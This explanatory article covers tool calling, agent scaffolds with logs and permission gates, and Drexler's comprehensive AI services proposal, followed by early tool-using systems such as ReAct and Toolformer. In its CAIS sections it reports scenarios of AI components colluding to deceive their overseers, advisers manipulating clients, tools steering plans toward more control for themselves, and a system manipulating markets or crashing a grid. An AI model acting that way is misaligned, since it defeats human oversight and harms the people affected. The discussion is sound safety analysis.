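# Tool calling and agent scaffolds compared with comprehensive AI services

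## What tool calls, scaffolds and services are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Tool calling connects the model to other software, so that its output can start a web search, change a file or move money. The connection runs through a scaffold, which is ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, stores its memory and determines when to stop. Developers also call it a harness or a runtime. The AI agents that companies now sell usually consist of a model, some tools and a scaffold.

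Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a proposal about the form very capable AI might take. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could be a property of a growing collection of task-focused services, with agents as one kind of product among them. He argued that this would be safer than a single general agent. Whether today's tool-calling systems are services in his sense depends on what determines each step they take.

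### Text in, text out

*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, describes each model call as a stateless mapping from a prompt to a response. Stateless means that nothing carries over from one call to the next. A conversation with a chatbot seems continuous because software sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one.

Weber (2026) writes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a survey of 22 systems, that "an LLM cannot act; it can only produce text." A model without tools can write "I have paid the invoice", but it cannot make the payment.

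When a model has tools, a program reads its output, looks for a request in an agreed format, and carries the request out. Weber points out that the function code, the addresses of outside services and the passwords are all in the surrounding system, and the model has none of them. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes this division of labour as a contract. The developer specifies which operations are available and what their inputs look like, and the model's output determines when to use an operation and with what values.

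### One invoice, message by message

Suppose a small firm has built an assistant for its accounts department, and a clerk pastes in an invoice from a paper supplier and asks the assistant to pay it. The messages in this example follow the format in Anthropic's guides. OpenAI's format differs mainly in its field names.

The scaffold first sends the model one request containing the clerk's message, the text of the invoice and a description of each available tool. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a tool description needs a name, an explanation of when and how to use the tool, and a JSON schema listing its parameters. JSON is a plain-text format for labelled data, and a schema specifies which labels must appear and what type of value each may take. The firm's tool is named `pay_invoice`, and its explanation is "Pays a registered supplier's invoice from the company's current account".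 It has four required parameters. The supplier's number and the invoice number are text, the amount is a number, and the currency must be EUR, GBP or USD.

This description is part of the prompt, and OpenAI bills developers for its length like any other text. The code behind the tool stays with the firm, so the prompt doesn't show whether `pay_invoice` sends money immediately or queues the payment for Friday unless the developer says so in the description.

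The model's response comes back with a stop reason, a short label for why the model stopped producing text. Here the label is `tool_use`, and the response contains this block:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_0417",
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "input": {
    "supplier_id": "S-118",
    "invoice_number": "2291",
    "amount": 1840.00,
    "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

A tool call is only this block of structured text, which names a function and its arguments. Nothing has happened at the bank yet. If the firm's software crashed now, or if nobody had written code to read the block, the invoice would stay unpaid.

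Next the scaffold checks the call. It looks up the name, extracts the arguments and compares them with the schema. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform to the schema in the first place, and recommends that developers always switch it on. Strict mode rules out a call with no currency, but if the schema asks only for a number, both 1,840 and 18,400 conform. To catch the wrong amount, the firm has to write its own rule about content, such as a comparison with the purchase order.

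The developer also chooses which arguments the model fills in. OpenAI advises against having the model supply arguments that the program already has. For example, if the order number for a refund is known from an earlier menu, code should pass it along. For the same reason, `pay_invoice` has no parameter for a bank account. The scaffold takes the account from the firm's register of suppliers, so a forged invoice with a swindler's account number cannot redirect the money through this tool. Adding an `account_number` parameter to the schema would let the model choose the account.

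If the check fails, the scaffold can send the error back as the result of the call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a call with a missing parameter. The developer returns an error message that names the parameter, and Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user.

If the check passes, the scaffold runs the payment code with the firm's credentials and waits for the bank's answer. It puts the answer in a result block, which repeats the identifier `toolu_0417` to match the result to the call. Because the model keeps nothing between requests, the scaffold has to send a new one containing the clerk's original message, the model's response and the new result, "Payment accepted, EUR 1,840.00".

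The model produces its next output from this longer prompt. It may tell the clerk that the supplier has been paid, which changes the stop reason and ends the loop. Or it may produce a second call, such as one to an email tool, and the scaffold repeats the cycle. Anthropic summarizes the cycle in one rule, which is to run the tools and continue while the stop reason is `tool_use`. The loop also ends if the model reaches a length limit or refuses, and a developer can add limits on time or the number of calls.

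### Where the log and the gate go

An action log and a permission gate are safeguards on this trace. The action log stores tool calls, their arguments and their results. The permission gate is a check by a person, a rule or another model that a call must pass before the scaffold executes it.

| Moment in the trace | What the log can hold | Permission gate |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold sends the request | The prompt and the tools on offer | None, though the model cannot use a tool missing from the list |
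| The model returns the call | Tool name, arguments, identifier, time | Here, before the payment code runs |
| The scaffold runs the payment | The bank's confirmation or an error | Too late for this payment |
| The scaffold returns the result | The text that goes back to the model | Too late for this payment |
| The model produces its next output | A final answer or another call | Here again, if there is another call |

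Luo and colleagues define the log entry formally by treating a run of the system as a series of calls. They write call *i* as (meta*ᵢ*, input*ᵢ*, output*ᵢ*), with output*ᵢ* = C*ᵢ*(input*ᵢ*), where C*ᵢ* is the model or tool that ran. The metadata covers such things as the component's name, version and settings. For the payment, the input is the four arguments and the output is the bank's response. The request to the model that led to the payment has its own entry, with the full prompt as input and the tool call as output.

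Their purpose was to train models on these records. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build such systems, likewise recommends logging prompts, tool calls, outputs and outcomes so that developers can find and fix failures. A firm may therefore keep a complete log for engineering reasons while nobody reads it as the payments go out. Oversight for safety also requires that people be able to notice a harmful action and prevent, stop or correct it in time.

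Xu sorts actions at the gate by how reversible they are. Read-only queries are low-risk and may run with little deliberation. Payments and software deployments are high-risk and call for extra verification or a person's confirmation. The firm could, for example, automatically pass payments under €500 to registered suppliers and require the clerk to approve all others. The gate and the log are not built into the trace, so developers can leave them out. Weber compares supervising models, which check other models' actions and block those that break a rule, to logging and authorisation in conventional software, because developers can add them to any design without altering it.

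The trace also assumes that the firm runs its own tools, which Anthropic says is by far the most common case. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, in a loop that may make several searches before the developer receives a response. The developer normally sees the call and its result together, after the call has run. The firm can log such a call, but a gate in its scaffold cannot stop it, because the call runs outside the scaffold.

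A single call can also carry out many actions. `pay_invoice` does one narrow thing, but OpenAI's guide also describes a tool whose only input is arbitrary Python code, which the application then runs. Anthropic publishes a ready-made tool for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. The log still gains one entry per call, and the gate still allows or blocks each call once, but the call's argument may be a whole program that performs many actions.

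### What picks the next step

The JSON block above could come from either a workflow or a model-directed loop. In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of model calls and tool calls, including any branches. The firm's workflow might have a model copy the supplier, number and amount from each invoice, compare them with the purchase order in ordinary code, and then either pay the invoice or pass it to a clerk. In a model-directed loop, the model's outputs determine each step, which tool to use, and when the task is done. The clerk could write "clear this month's supplier invoices", and the model's outputs would determine which invoice to open first and whether to query a suspicious one. Anthropic drew this distinction in 2024, and many developers have since adopted it.

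A log entry for a payment can look the same in both systems, but they differ in the locus of control, meaning whether the model, the scaffold or people decide the goals, next steps, permissions and when to stop. A developer can shift this control by changing small settings. OpenAI explains that the model decides by default when to use tools and how many, but a developer can force it to call exactly one named function or forbid tools for a given step. Weber's survey shows that the locus of control affects how many model calls a task takes. Workflows fix the number in advance, while coding agents, which write and test software in a loop, have no upper bound.

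The word "agent" does little to distinguish such systems. Weber applies it to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, and notes that other authors require planning or some autonomy. Luo and colleagues count any software that includes a model call. The older worry about AI concerned the more specific idea of a unitary agent, a single system that holds goals, makes plans and acts on them.

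In Drexler's account, a service is an AI system that does a particular task, with bounds on what it delivers, the resources it uses and how long it runs. His standard example is translation. The system receives a text, returns a translation and is then finished, however much it had to learn about the world to translate well. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the debate over his report, contrasts this with a general agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A service is defined by its bounds rather than its intelligence, so it may be extremely capable.

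People who worried about general agents asked for systems made of separate parts, each with a bounded job and open to inspection. The accounts assistant appears to fit that description. It has a tool with four typed arguments, a scaffold in code that the firm's programmers can read, a log that records every call, and a point at which a clerk can stop a payment. Larger products look even more divided. Weber, working largely from vendors' own documentation, found that the coding agents of four major providers all run a loop that hands work to subagents, which are additional models with their own prompts and tools. These products may really resemble systems of services, or each may be a general agent whose work passes through separate tools.

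## 2019: the comprehensive AI services proposal and the first objections

Drexler's report gives a fuller account of how a system of services differs from a general agent with tools. He wrote it as a series of shared documents between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. Drexler was already known for his work on nanotechnology. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, points out that his proposal for AI services over a self-improving machine parallels his earlier argument for precise atomic-scale manufacturing over self-copying machines.

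In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom developed this idea into a detailed account of danger in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent. Drexler accepted much of this reasoning about agents but denied that advanced AI had to be an agent.

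### Services as the starting point

Drexler proposed that engineers start with the task, specifying a behaviour and asking how to implement it, rather than imagining a complex system and asking how it will behave. Software developers already work this way. For example, a delivery app that needs a route calls a mapping service, and the app's developers don't have to know how that service computes the route. In Drexler's usage, the client of a service can be a person or another program, such as the delivery app.

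Drexler argued that a collection of bounded services can handle new tasks because making a new service is itself a task. Suppose a shipping company wants software to check a kind of customs form that no existing service can read. Development services would question the company's staff about the job, propose a design, train and test it, and monitor it after release. The company would then have a service that checks the form, and none of the systems involved would need to be able to do everything. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop that January, used the slogan that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning that the collection as a whole is general if development services can eventually cover any task that people ask for.

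Drexler also had to explain why very intelligent services would not behave like Bostrom's agents. He used another of Bostrom's arguments, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a goal as small as translating one sentence. Such a system gains nothing from extra computers, or from continuing to exist once it has delivered the translation.

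A goal with a narrow subject can still call for vast resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler's definition of a service rules this out by limiting resources and time. He thought that practical tasks nearly always come with such limits, because clients want results soon and at a reasonable cost.

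He expected strong optimisation, meaning a hard search for the best-performing design, to tighten these bounds. Just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, he argued, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, because the ability would use computing power without improving the translations. This reasoning depends on developers treating unused abilities as waste. If one broadly capable system is cheaper to build than many narrow ones, developers have a reason to build the broad system instead.

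### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

Drexler believed that an intelligence explosion could happen without any agent at its centre. He assumed that advances in AI would let people automate all human tasks step by step, including the parts of AI research that people still do. This automation would speed up AI research, which would produce further advances.

In Drexler's proposal, AI improves through a research process that uses many tools, and no tool has to rewrite itself. He cites 2017 work in which researchers used machine learning to find better neural network designs and training algorithms. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and he expected research to depend on this kind of human insight for some time.

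Drexler argued that people could control a very fast research process without slowing it, because they could guide and monitor it from outside the research loop. Guiding it means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring it means watching the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, ready to intervene. He distinguished both from participating, in which people do some of the research and can hold it up. He explicitly set aside the question of which misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should intervene, which leaves much of the practical problem of oversight open.

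The proposal also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who lost the ability to form new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system, freezing it, and releasing a version that performs the task without learning further.

Drexler's main example is the self-driving car. If *N* cars send their experience to one development centre, the centre gathers a given amount of driving experience in 1/*N* of the time a single car would need, and the training cost per car falls in the same proportion. If developers promptly correct the cause of each new kind of error, any given car has at most a 1/*N* chance of encountering that error. Besides these economic advantages, the arrangement matters for safety because developers can test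 each version before release, and cars on the road then run that version unchanged.

### Joining services together

Drexler expected broadly capable systems to coordinate narrower ones, much as organisations of people do. His most detailed illustration is a service for engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns the conversation into an informal description of the product. Another translates the description into technical specifications, consulting the client as they change. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the requirements. Useful designs go into a library for later projects. None of the components has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

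Drexler proposed a way to match requests with the right services at a much larger scale, which he called tiling task-space. Neural networks can represent tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together. Software could then match each request to the nearest services. If no suitable service were nearby, it could send the request to services that develop new ones. As services covered more of the space, like tiles on a floor, the whole system would approach general ability.

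Drexler relied on controlling what passes between components, and did not expect people to understand the neural networks inside them. A component cannot pass on information that it never received, so developers can limit what it knows by limiting its inputs. They can also watch which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food, and Drexler suggested that a request for help making nerve poisons should trigger a warning. A log of tool calls gives people much the same evidence.

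### When components would collude

Services could also check one another, with some proposing plans and others criticising them. Many safety researchers doubted that this would work for superintelligent systems, because the proposers and critics might cooperate to deceive people. Drexler replied that collusion depends on conditions that developers can largely choose.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
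|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The scheme survives | The scheme fails |
| Histories and objectives | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Decisions | Repeated, with actions that all can observe | Made once, with most actions hidden |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Shared by all | Missing in many important respects |

He thought that good engineering would tend to produce the conditions in the right-hand column. Developers who want better answers have reason to ask several different systems and have others check for mistakes, and any one of these systems could expose a deception. Developers can start every task from a fixed copy with no memory of earlier tasks, so that a system cannot help another in return for earlier help. They can also give each system only the information its task requires.

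This argument is about incentives and design, and no experiment supports it. Drexler observed that the opposing case was no better developed, quoting the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that nobody had yet given an explicit argument for robust collusion that he could assess. Drexler's conclusion also holds only for systems that meet his conditions. A hundred copies of one model with a shared memory would meet the condition about the number of systems but fail most of the others.

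### A forecast and a recommendation

The slides describe the approach as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that AI already develops as a growing set of services, and that this path will lead to superintelligent performance before anyone builds the kind of general agent Bostrom described. The prescriptive claim is that developers should keep to this path because it is safer. In the report, Drexler calls it fortunate that the two claims agree, since people are more likely to adopt a safety strategy that goes along with the industry's momentum.

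The forecast and the safety claim could each be true without the other. Companies might deliver AI as services and still find the combined system dangerous. Bounded services might also be safer even if companies made more money from general agents. Evidence that products now consist of many parts therefore supports the forecast but does little to show whether this structure is safer.

Drexler's forecast was also more limited than the slogan about AGI suggests, because he expected someone to build general agents unless others actively prevented it. He thought these agents offered "no compelling value" once services could do the same work, but he expected them anyway because so many people wanted to build them. He hoped superintelligent security services would already be in place by then. He asked that the services model receive substantial, "arguably predominant", weight in thinking about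 AI safety.

Drexler acknowledged that AI services could themselves be dangerous. They could help people build dangerous agents, or help criminals and hostile states. Legitimate services could destroy jobs or privacy, and others could please the people they harmed, as addictive games do. Separate services might also interact to produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. For example, someone could give a learning system access to the internet, including other AI services, with the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring down the price.

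### Six properties for comparison

Drexler revised his model in 2023 and said in 2026 that events had matched it, so a fair comparison has to start from what he wrote in 2019. The report's arguments rely on six properties, though it doesn't present them as a checklist.

| Property | Meaning in the 2019 model | Evidence against it in a later system |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised components | Developers optimise each component for a known task, though it may draw on broad knowledge | One general model does nearly every job under different prompts |
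| Tasks bounded in scope, resources and time | A component delivers a result within a budget and stops | The system pursues an open-ended aim with no fixed limit |
| Goals supplied from outside for each task | A client sets the task, and the component has no aims of its own beyond it | The system chooses its own tasks or carries aims from one task to another |
| Learning kept apart from acting | Developers train and test a version, then release it unchanged | The system alters itself during use, or stored memories change its behaviour without a new test |
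| Composition through designed interfaces that people can inspect | Components have known roles, and people can follow what passes between them | Components settle their own division of labour or exchange material that people cannot follow |
| Diverse components that check one another without colluding | Proposers and critics differ in training, information and objectives | The checker is a copy of the system it checks, or shares its memory and aims |

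Drexler's comprehensive AI services model is compatible with some familiar features of modern AI. It allows agents with bounded tasks, components with very broad knowledge, and training by trial and error, and it does not require people to approve every action.

A product can have some of the properties without the others. In the accounts assistant described earlier, the `pay_invoice` tool is specialised and bounded, and the clerk supplies the goal. But the language model that calls the tool can also write poetry or plan a holiday. If the firm lets the model's output determine every step, the specialised tool only carries out the general model's decisions.

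The properties also protect people in different ways. Limits on goals and time are meant to remove the incentive to seek power. Fixed versions and visible interfaces give people a chance to find faults, and independent critics may catch faults that people miss. Even with excellent interfaces, a product with open-ended goals would lack the protection that Drexler's reply to Bostrom depends on.

### Whether tasks divide

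The first critics agreed with much of the forecast. Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, thought it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he worried that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weaker ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

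Ngo used his own essay as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, which he kept in mind as he wrote, and writing the essay changed that impression. He could not see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing, or what information the two would exchange.

Ngo objected to requiring people to specify the modules' roles and interfaces, or even to understand them, because he thought people are not clever enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. He accepted that a neural network may well divide its work into modules internally. By 2019, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output with no hand-designed stages between, had beaten more structured designs on many tasks. Dropping the requirement would preserve efficiency but make the concept of a service too broad to be useful. If any useful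 computation counts as a service, Ngo wrote, each lobe of the human brain is a service too, and a person is a system of services with all the usual dangers.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report that month, made a similar forecast. He expected structured systems to come first because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to replace them as computing power and data increased. Computer vision and language processing had already made this shift, and robotics seemed to be following. Ngo added that people use many of the same mental faculties for different jobs. If different services needed the same faculties, it would take less work to build those once, in a single system that could learn new tasks quickly.

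Drexler had answered part of this in the report. He agreed that end-to-end training works well for a particular task, but argued that a general system has many tasks with different goals. He thought it implausible that a single training process would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving, when researchers still had trouble transferring learning between similar video games. Separate components can also supply knowledge that a single task would rarely teach. Children seldom chase balls into the road, so a car trained only on roads may learn little about this behaviour, while a component trained more widely on human behaviour would have many examples from playgrounds.

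His other reply was that a unified agent only looks simpler than a collection of services, because it would need the same abilities and combining them in one system hides the work of building and coordinating them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent gets its abilities without that work, but it doesn't settle Ngo's point that training may find better connections between those abilities than people can design. The evidence about video games was stronger against Ngo's point, but it described the methods of 2017, and better training could overturn it.

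### Whether people would keep the decisions

A different objection concerned market competition. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016), a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, considered a proposal to confine AI to tasks such as classification and prediction while people approve and carry out every action. He argued that such tools would lose to agents that act for themselves, which would be more useful because they wouldn't have to wait for people. He also expected agents to be more intelligent because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions by rewarding good results, and even prediction involves choices, such as which data to examine next and when to stop computing. A system that learns to make those choices well should predict better.

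This argument is strongest against a stricter proposal than Drexler's, because his services include agents and he expected people to hand over fast decisions in areas such as missile defence and financial trading. He thought there was little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and people usually have time to choose among them. Drexler pointed out that the United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the plans called for a very rapid response.

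Ngo doubted that chief executives would keep their place for long. If a chief executive cannot improve on the strategy one AI system recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the company gains nothing by keeping one. Firms would then join their narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats, but they differed on how strongly competition would push companies towards it. Much of ordinary business also falls between Drexler's two cases, split-second reactions and grand strategy. Running an accounts department for a year is one example, and Drexler gave little guidance on who would control such work.

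Keeping the final decision is also worth less if the adviser manipulates it. Drexler addressed this with a distinction that a little notation makes clear. Let *V*(*a*) be the expected value of the outcome if the client follows advice *a*, let *V*₀ be the value if the client ignores it, and let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the client follows it. A system optimised for results will maximise

*p*(*a*)*V*(*a*) + (1 − *p*(*a*))*V*₀.

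Whenever the advice is better than nothing, the system can raise this total by making the advice more persuasive, for instance by understating the risks. Drexler proposed optimising only *V*(*a*), the value of the outcome if the client accepts. This removes the probability of acceptance from the objective, and so removes the reward for manipulation. He conceded that companies competing for customers might still prefer systems that tell people what they like to hear.

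The rule leaves another problem unsolved. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, describes asking an AI tool for the best plan to achieve some goal using the resources of the person who controls it. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more effective than any of the others, so the best plan probably uses it. Such a plan can have the highest *V*(*a*) even though the system did nothing to make it persuasive. Safety would then depend on the person or the critics who examine the plan recognising how much control it gives the AI.

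### Whether bounded services could form a long-term planner

A large project carried out by services needs something to divide the work, assign it and respond when a part fails. Ngo thought this overseer would be the weak point of the model. It would need broad knowledge of the world and skill in planning, and it would have to keep working until the project ended. If it had goals of its own, it could use every other service to pursue them, even if each of those services was bounded and harmless when tested individually.

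Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services as well. The result might resemble the design service, which has separate components to interpret requests, generate plans and test them. But Ngo's earlier objection also applies here, because a company could find a single learned overseer more effective.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, raised a similar problem in response to Shah's summary. He asked how anyone could build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology would be. There are few past cases to train on, and the answer depends on social situations that have never occurred. A general reasoner might manage it, but people who had one could use it in place of many narrow services. Shah admitted he had no detailed account of how such a service would work. He compared comprehensive AI services to a method in which AI systems break a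 question into smaller ones until each is easy enough to answer. That method assumes that hard questions can be broken up.

Dai also questioned the order of events. Drexler's defence against rogue agents depends on people having time to prepare, using superintelligent services, before any such agent exists. Dai asked why nobody would combine services into a general agent as soon as they were good enough, particularly if being first offered a chance at world power. The report's answer is that services grow out of existing research, while an AGI agent would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah offered some support for this, pointing out that the training methods of the time all optimised performance over a limited period and that it was unclear how to use them to produce a system with unlimited aims.

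After further correspondence with Drexler, Shah separated two questions that the debate had often treated as one. The first was whether future systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque, and he still expected integrated systems to prevail. The second was whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals of its own. He thought it reasonable to predict that such systems would specialise in bounded tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans. On this view, a system could lack the inspectable structure Drexler described and still avoid the behaviour Bostrom feared.

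Shah remained worried about planning that develops inside a trained system. Drexler's separation of learning from competence applies to a system that stops changing when its training ends, but Shah pointed out that a system can learn or plan while it is in use. If it has an external memory, it can store a plan there and resume it later, even if it was trained only on short, bounded episodes.

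## 2022 to 2023: general models are given tools

By 2022, language models seemed to support the critics who had expected integrated systems to win. One large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, could translate, summarise and answer questions without a separate system for each job. But these models got long sums wrong and could not look up today's date, tasks that much simpler programs do perfectly. Over the next year or so, developers connected the models to such programs. They also had the general model choose the next step, which separate routing software had done before.

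### A router that picks the expert

The design closest to Drexler's picture came first. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, combined a general model with more limited components, called experts. MRKL stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. The experts include small language models tuned for one kind of task and ordinary programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a company database. A specialised neural network, called the router, sends each question to the expert best able to answer it. The answer may go to the user or on to another expert.

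The router therefore chooses which of the developers' experts to use next. This resembles Drexler's scheme for matching requests to services, except that a request that fits no expert goes to the large general model instead of leading to a new service. MRKL also has several properties that Drexler relied on. Developers train each expert separately, so adding one cannot damage the others, and only the router needs retraining.

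AI21 built a version called Jurassic-X, and Karpas and colleagues tested how well it passes sums to a calculator. People describe sums in many ways ("I lost one ball" may mean a subtraction), so a neural network first has to extract the numbers and the operation. Karpas and colleagues tuned a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to do this, using only single-digit sums as examples. In their tests, it then made no errors on additions of up to nine digits. GPT-3, which had no calculator, got 80% of three-digit additions right, 26% of four-digit ones and 9% of five-digit ones.

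The calculator was reliable, so every wrong answer came from what the network passed to it. These errors were common when the wording differed from the training examples. After training on sums written in digits, the system got only 16% right when the numbers were written as words. After training on single operations, it got about 1% right on questions such as "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8". With a log of the sums the calculator received, a person could at least tell whether an error came from interpretation or arithmetic.

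AI21 offered Jurassic-X to a few partners as a pilot. General models that select their own tools have since taken over the router's job.

### Reasoning between actions

Five months later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google, let a general model choose each step. The name combines "reason" and "act". Suppose a question asks which of two magazines is older. The model might first write that it needs both founding dates, then produce an action, such as a search for the first magazine. Software returns the opening sentences of the magazine's Wikipedia article. The model can then produce more reasoning, another search, or a `finish` action containing the answer.

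Let *A* be the set of actions that affect the outside world, such as searches, and let *L* be the set of all possible pieces of text. An ordinary agent picks its next action from *A*, given its context *c*, the record of everything it has done and observed so far. ReAct enlarges the choice to *A* ∪ *L*. A piece of reasoning from *L*, which the paper calls a thought, does not affect the outside world. The scaffold only adds it to the context, where it can influence what the model produces next.

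The researchers did no training for their main results. They prompted PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, with one to six worked examples. Programmers still decided which actions were available and capped the Wikipedia tasks at five or seven steps. Within those limits, the model chose what to do and when to stop.

| Task | Reasoning only | Actions only | ReAct | Systems trained for the task |
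|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need two or more Wikipedia articles | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% | 67.5% |
| FEVER: checking claims against Wikipedia | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 89.5% |
| ALFWorld: household chores in a text game | not tested | 45% | 71% | 37% |
| WebShop: finding a product that meets a description | not tested | 30.1% | 40.0% | 29.1% |

The gains were largest where the model had to act many times. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning with no tools. The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, but even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best prompt without thoughts. Human experts succeeded on 59.6% of the WebShop tasks, well above any of the systems.

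Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA runs to see why they succeeded or failed. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools, and none of ReAct's. But bad reasoning caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without tools, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

They argued that ReAct also made a model easier to understand and control, because a person could read the thoughts to see why it took each action and edit them to change what it did next. Later experiments weaken this claim. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resembled the test problem, not to the mixing of thoughts with actions or the particular content of the thoughts. It also found that replacing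 words in the examples with synonyms could disrupt the results. If the content of a thought has little effect on the next action, reading it reveals little about why the model acted, though the searches and their results are still good evidence of what happened.

The pattern is still in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same cycle of thought, action and observation in a system for 3D printing. In most commercial products, though, companies have replaced the worked examples in the original prompts with models trained to use tools.

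ReAct reached many programmers through LangChain, an open-source library that the software engineer Harrison Chase released in October 2022. LangChain supplied scaffold code so that developers did not have to write their own. Programmers fixed the order of steps in its "chains", while the model chose the steps in its "agents", at first mostly through ReAct prompts. One early agent was named after MRKL, but it used a general model with a list of tools in its prompt to do the routing. LangChain's developers later rebuilt its agents on LangGraph, a library that gives programmers more control over the order of steps.

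### A model that learns to insert calls

ReAct depended on people to write the examples. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta, wanted a model to use its own predictions to learn when a tool would help. They started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and a large collection of web text. After seeing a few examples for each tool, GPT-J inserted possible calls throughout the text. Software then ran every call and kept the useful ones.

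The test for a useful call was whether it made the following words easier to predict. Take a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A call to a calculator just before "29%" returns 0.29, which makes the next words much easier to predict. The researchers measured the model's prediction error, or loss, over roughly the next five tokens (words or pieces of words), giving the nearest ones the most weight. Let *L*⁺ be the loss when the model sees the call and its result. Let *L*⁻ be the smaller of two other losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. They kept the call if

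*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that they set for each tool. Comparing against a call with no result matters because the wording of a call can itself give away the answer.

Finally, they trained GPT-J on the same text with the surviving calls in place. Useful calls were rare for some tools, and more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand calculator calls. The test was also sometimes wrong. A Wikipedia search for "Fast train success", prompted by an advertising slogan, returned a passage about a hit single and scored higher than a helpful translation call.

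The finished model, Toolformer, scored 40%, 29% and 44% on three sets of arithmetic word problems. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14%, 10% and 20%. Toolformer called the calculator on 98% of these problems. GPT-3 did better on general-knowledge questions, partly because Toolformer could not reword a search that had returned nothing useful.

Toolformer chose whether to call a tool, which one, and with what input, but a setting in the surrounding code strongly affected whether it made a call. The code started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if ordinary text was more likely. On one set of questions, this raised the share of answers with a call from 8.5% to 100%, and accuracy from 19% to 26%. The code also allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. Even without this limit, Toolformer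 could not have learned to feed one tool's output into another, because its training text contained no examples.

Two of its five tools, a question-answering system and a translator, were trained language models like some of MRKL's experts. The other three were a calculator, a calendar and a Wikipedia search engine. All five only return information, and the method depends on this because it runs every candidate call before judging whether the call was useful. Doing the same with the `pay_invoice` tool would send thousands of payments. Later developers have mostly trained models on examples of complete tool use or rewarded them for finishing tasks, which can teach them to make a sequence of calls.

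### Plugins put tools in front of the public

OpenAI brought tools to ordinary users in March 2023. *ChatGPT plugins* announced connections to services such as Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram, along with a web browser and a Python interpreter that OpenAI ran itself. Each company described its service in a short file, and OpenAI put the descriptions of the enabled plugins into the model's prompt. Users chose which outside plugins to enable for a conversation, and the model determined when to call them.

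Most of these plugins connected the model to existing conventional software. A travel company, for example, could offer a plugin by exposing its booking system, without training a neural network. The company's system held the specialised information about flights and prices, while the general model interpreted the user's request and chose which queries to send.

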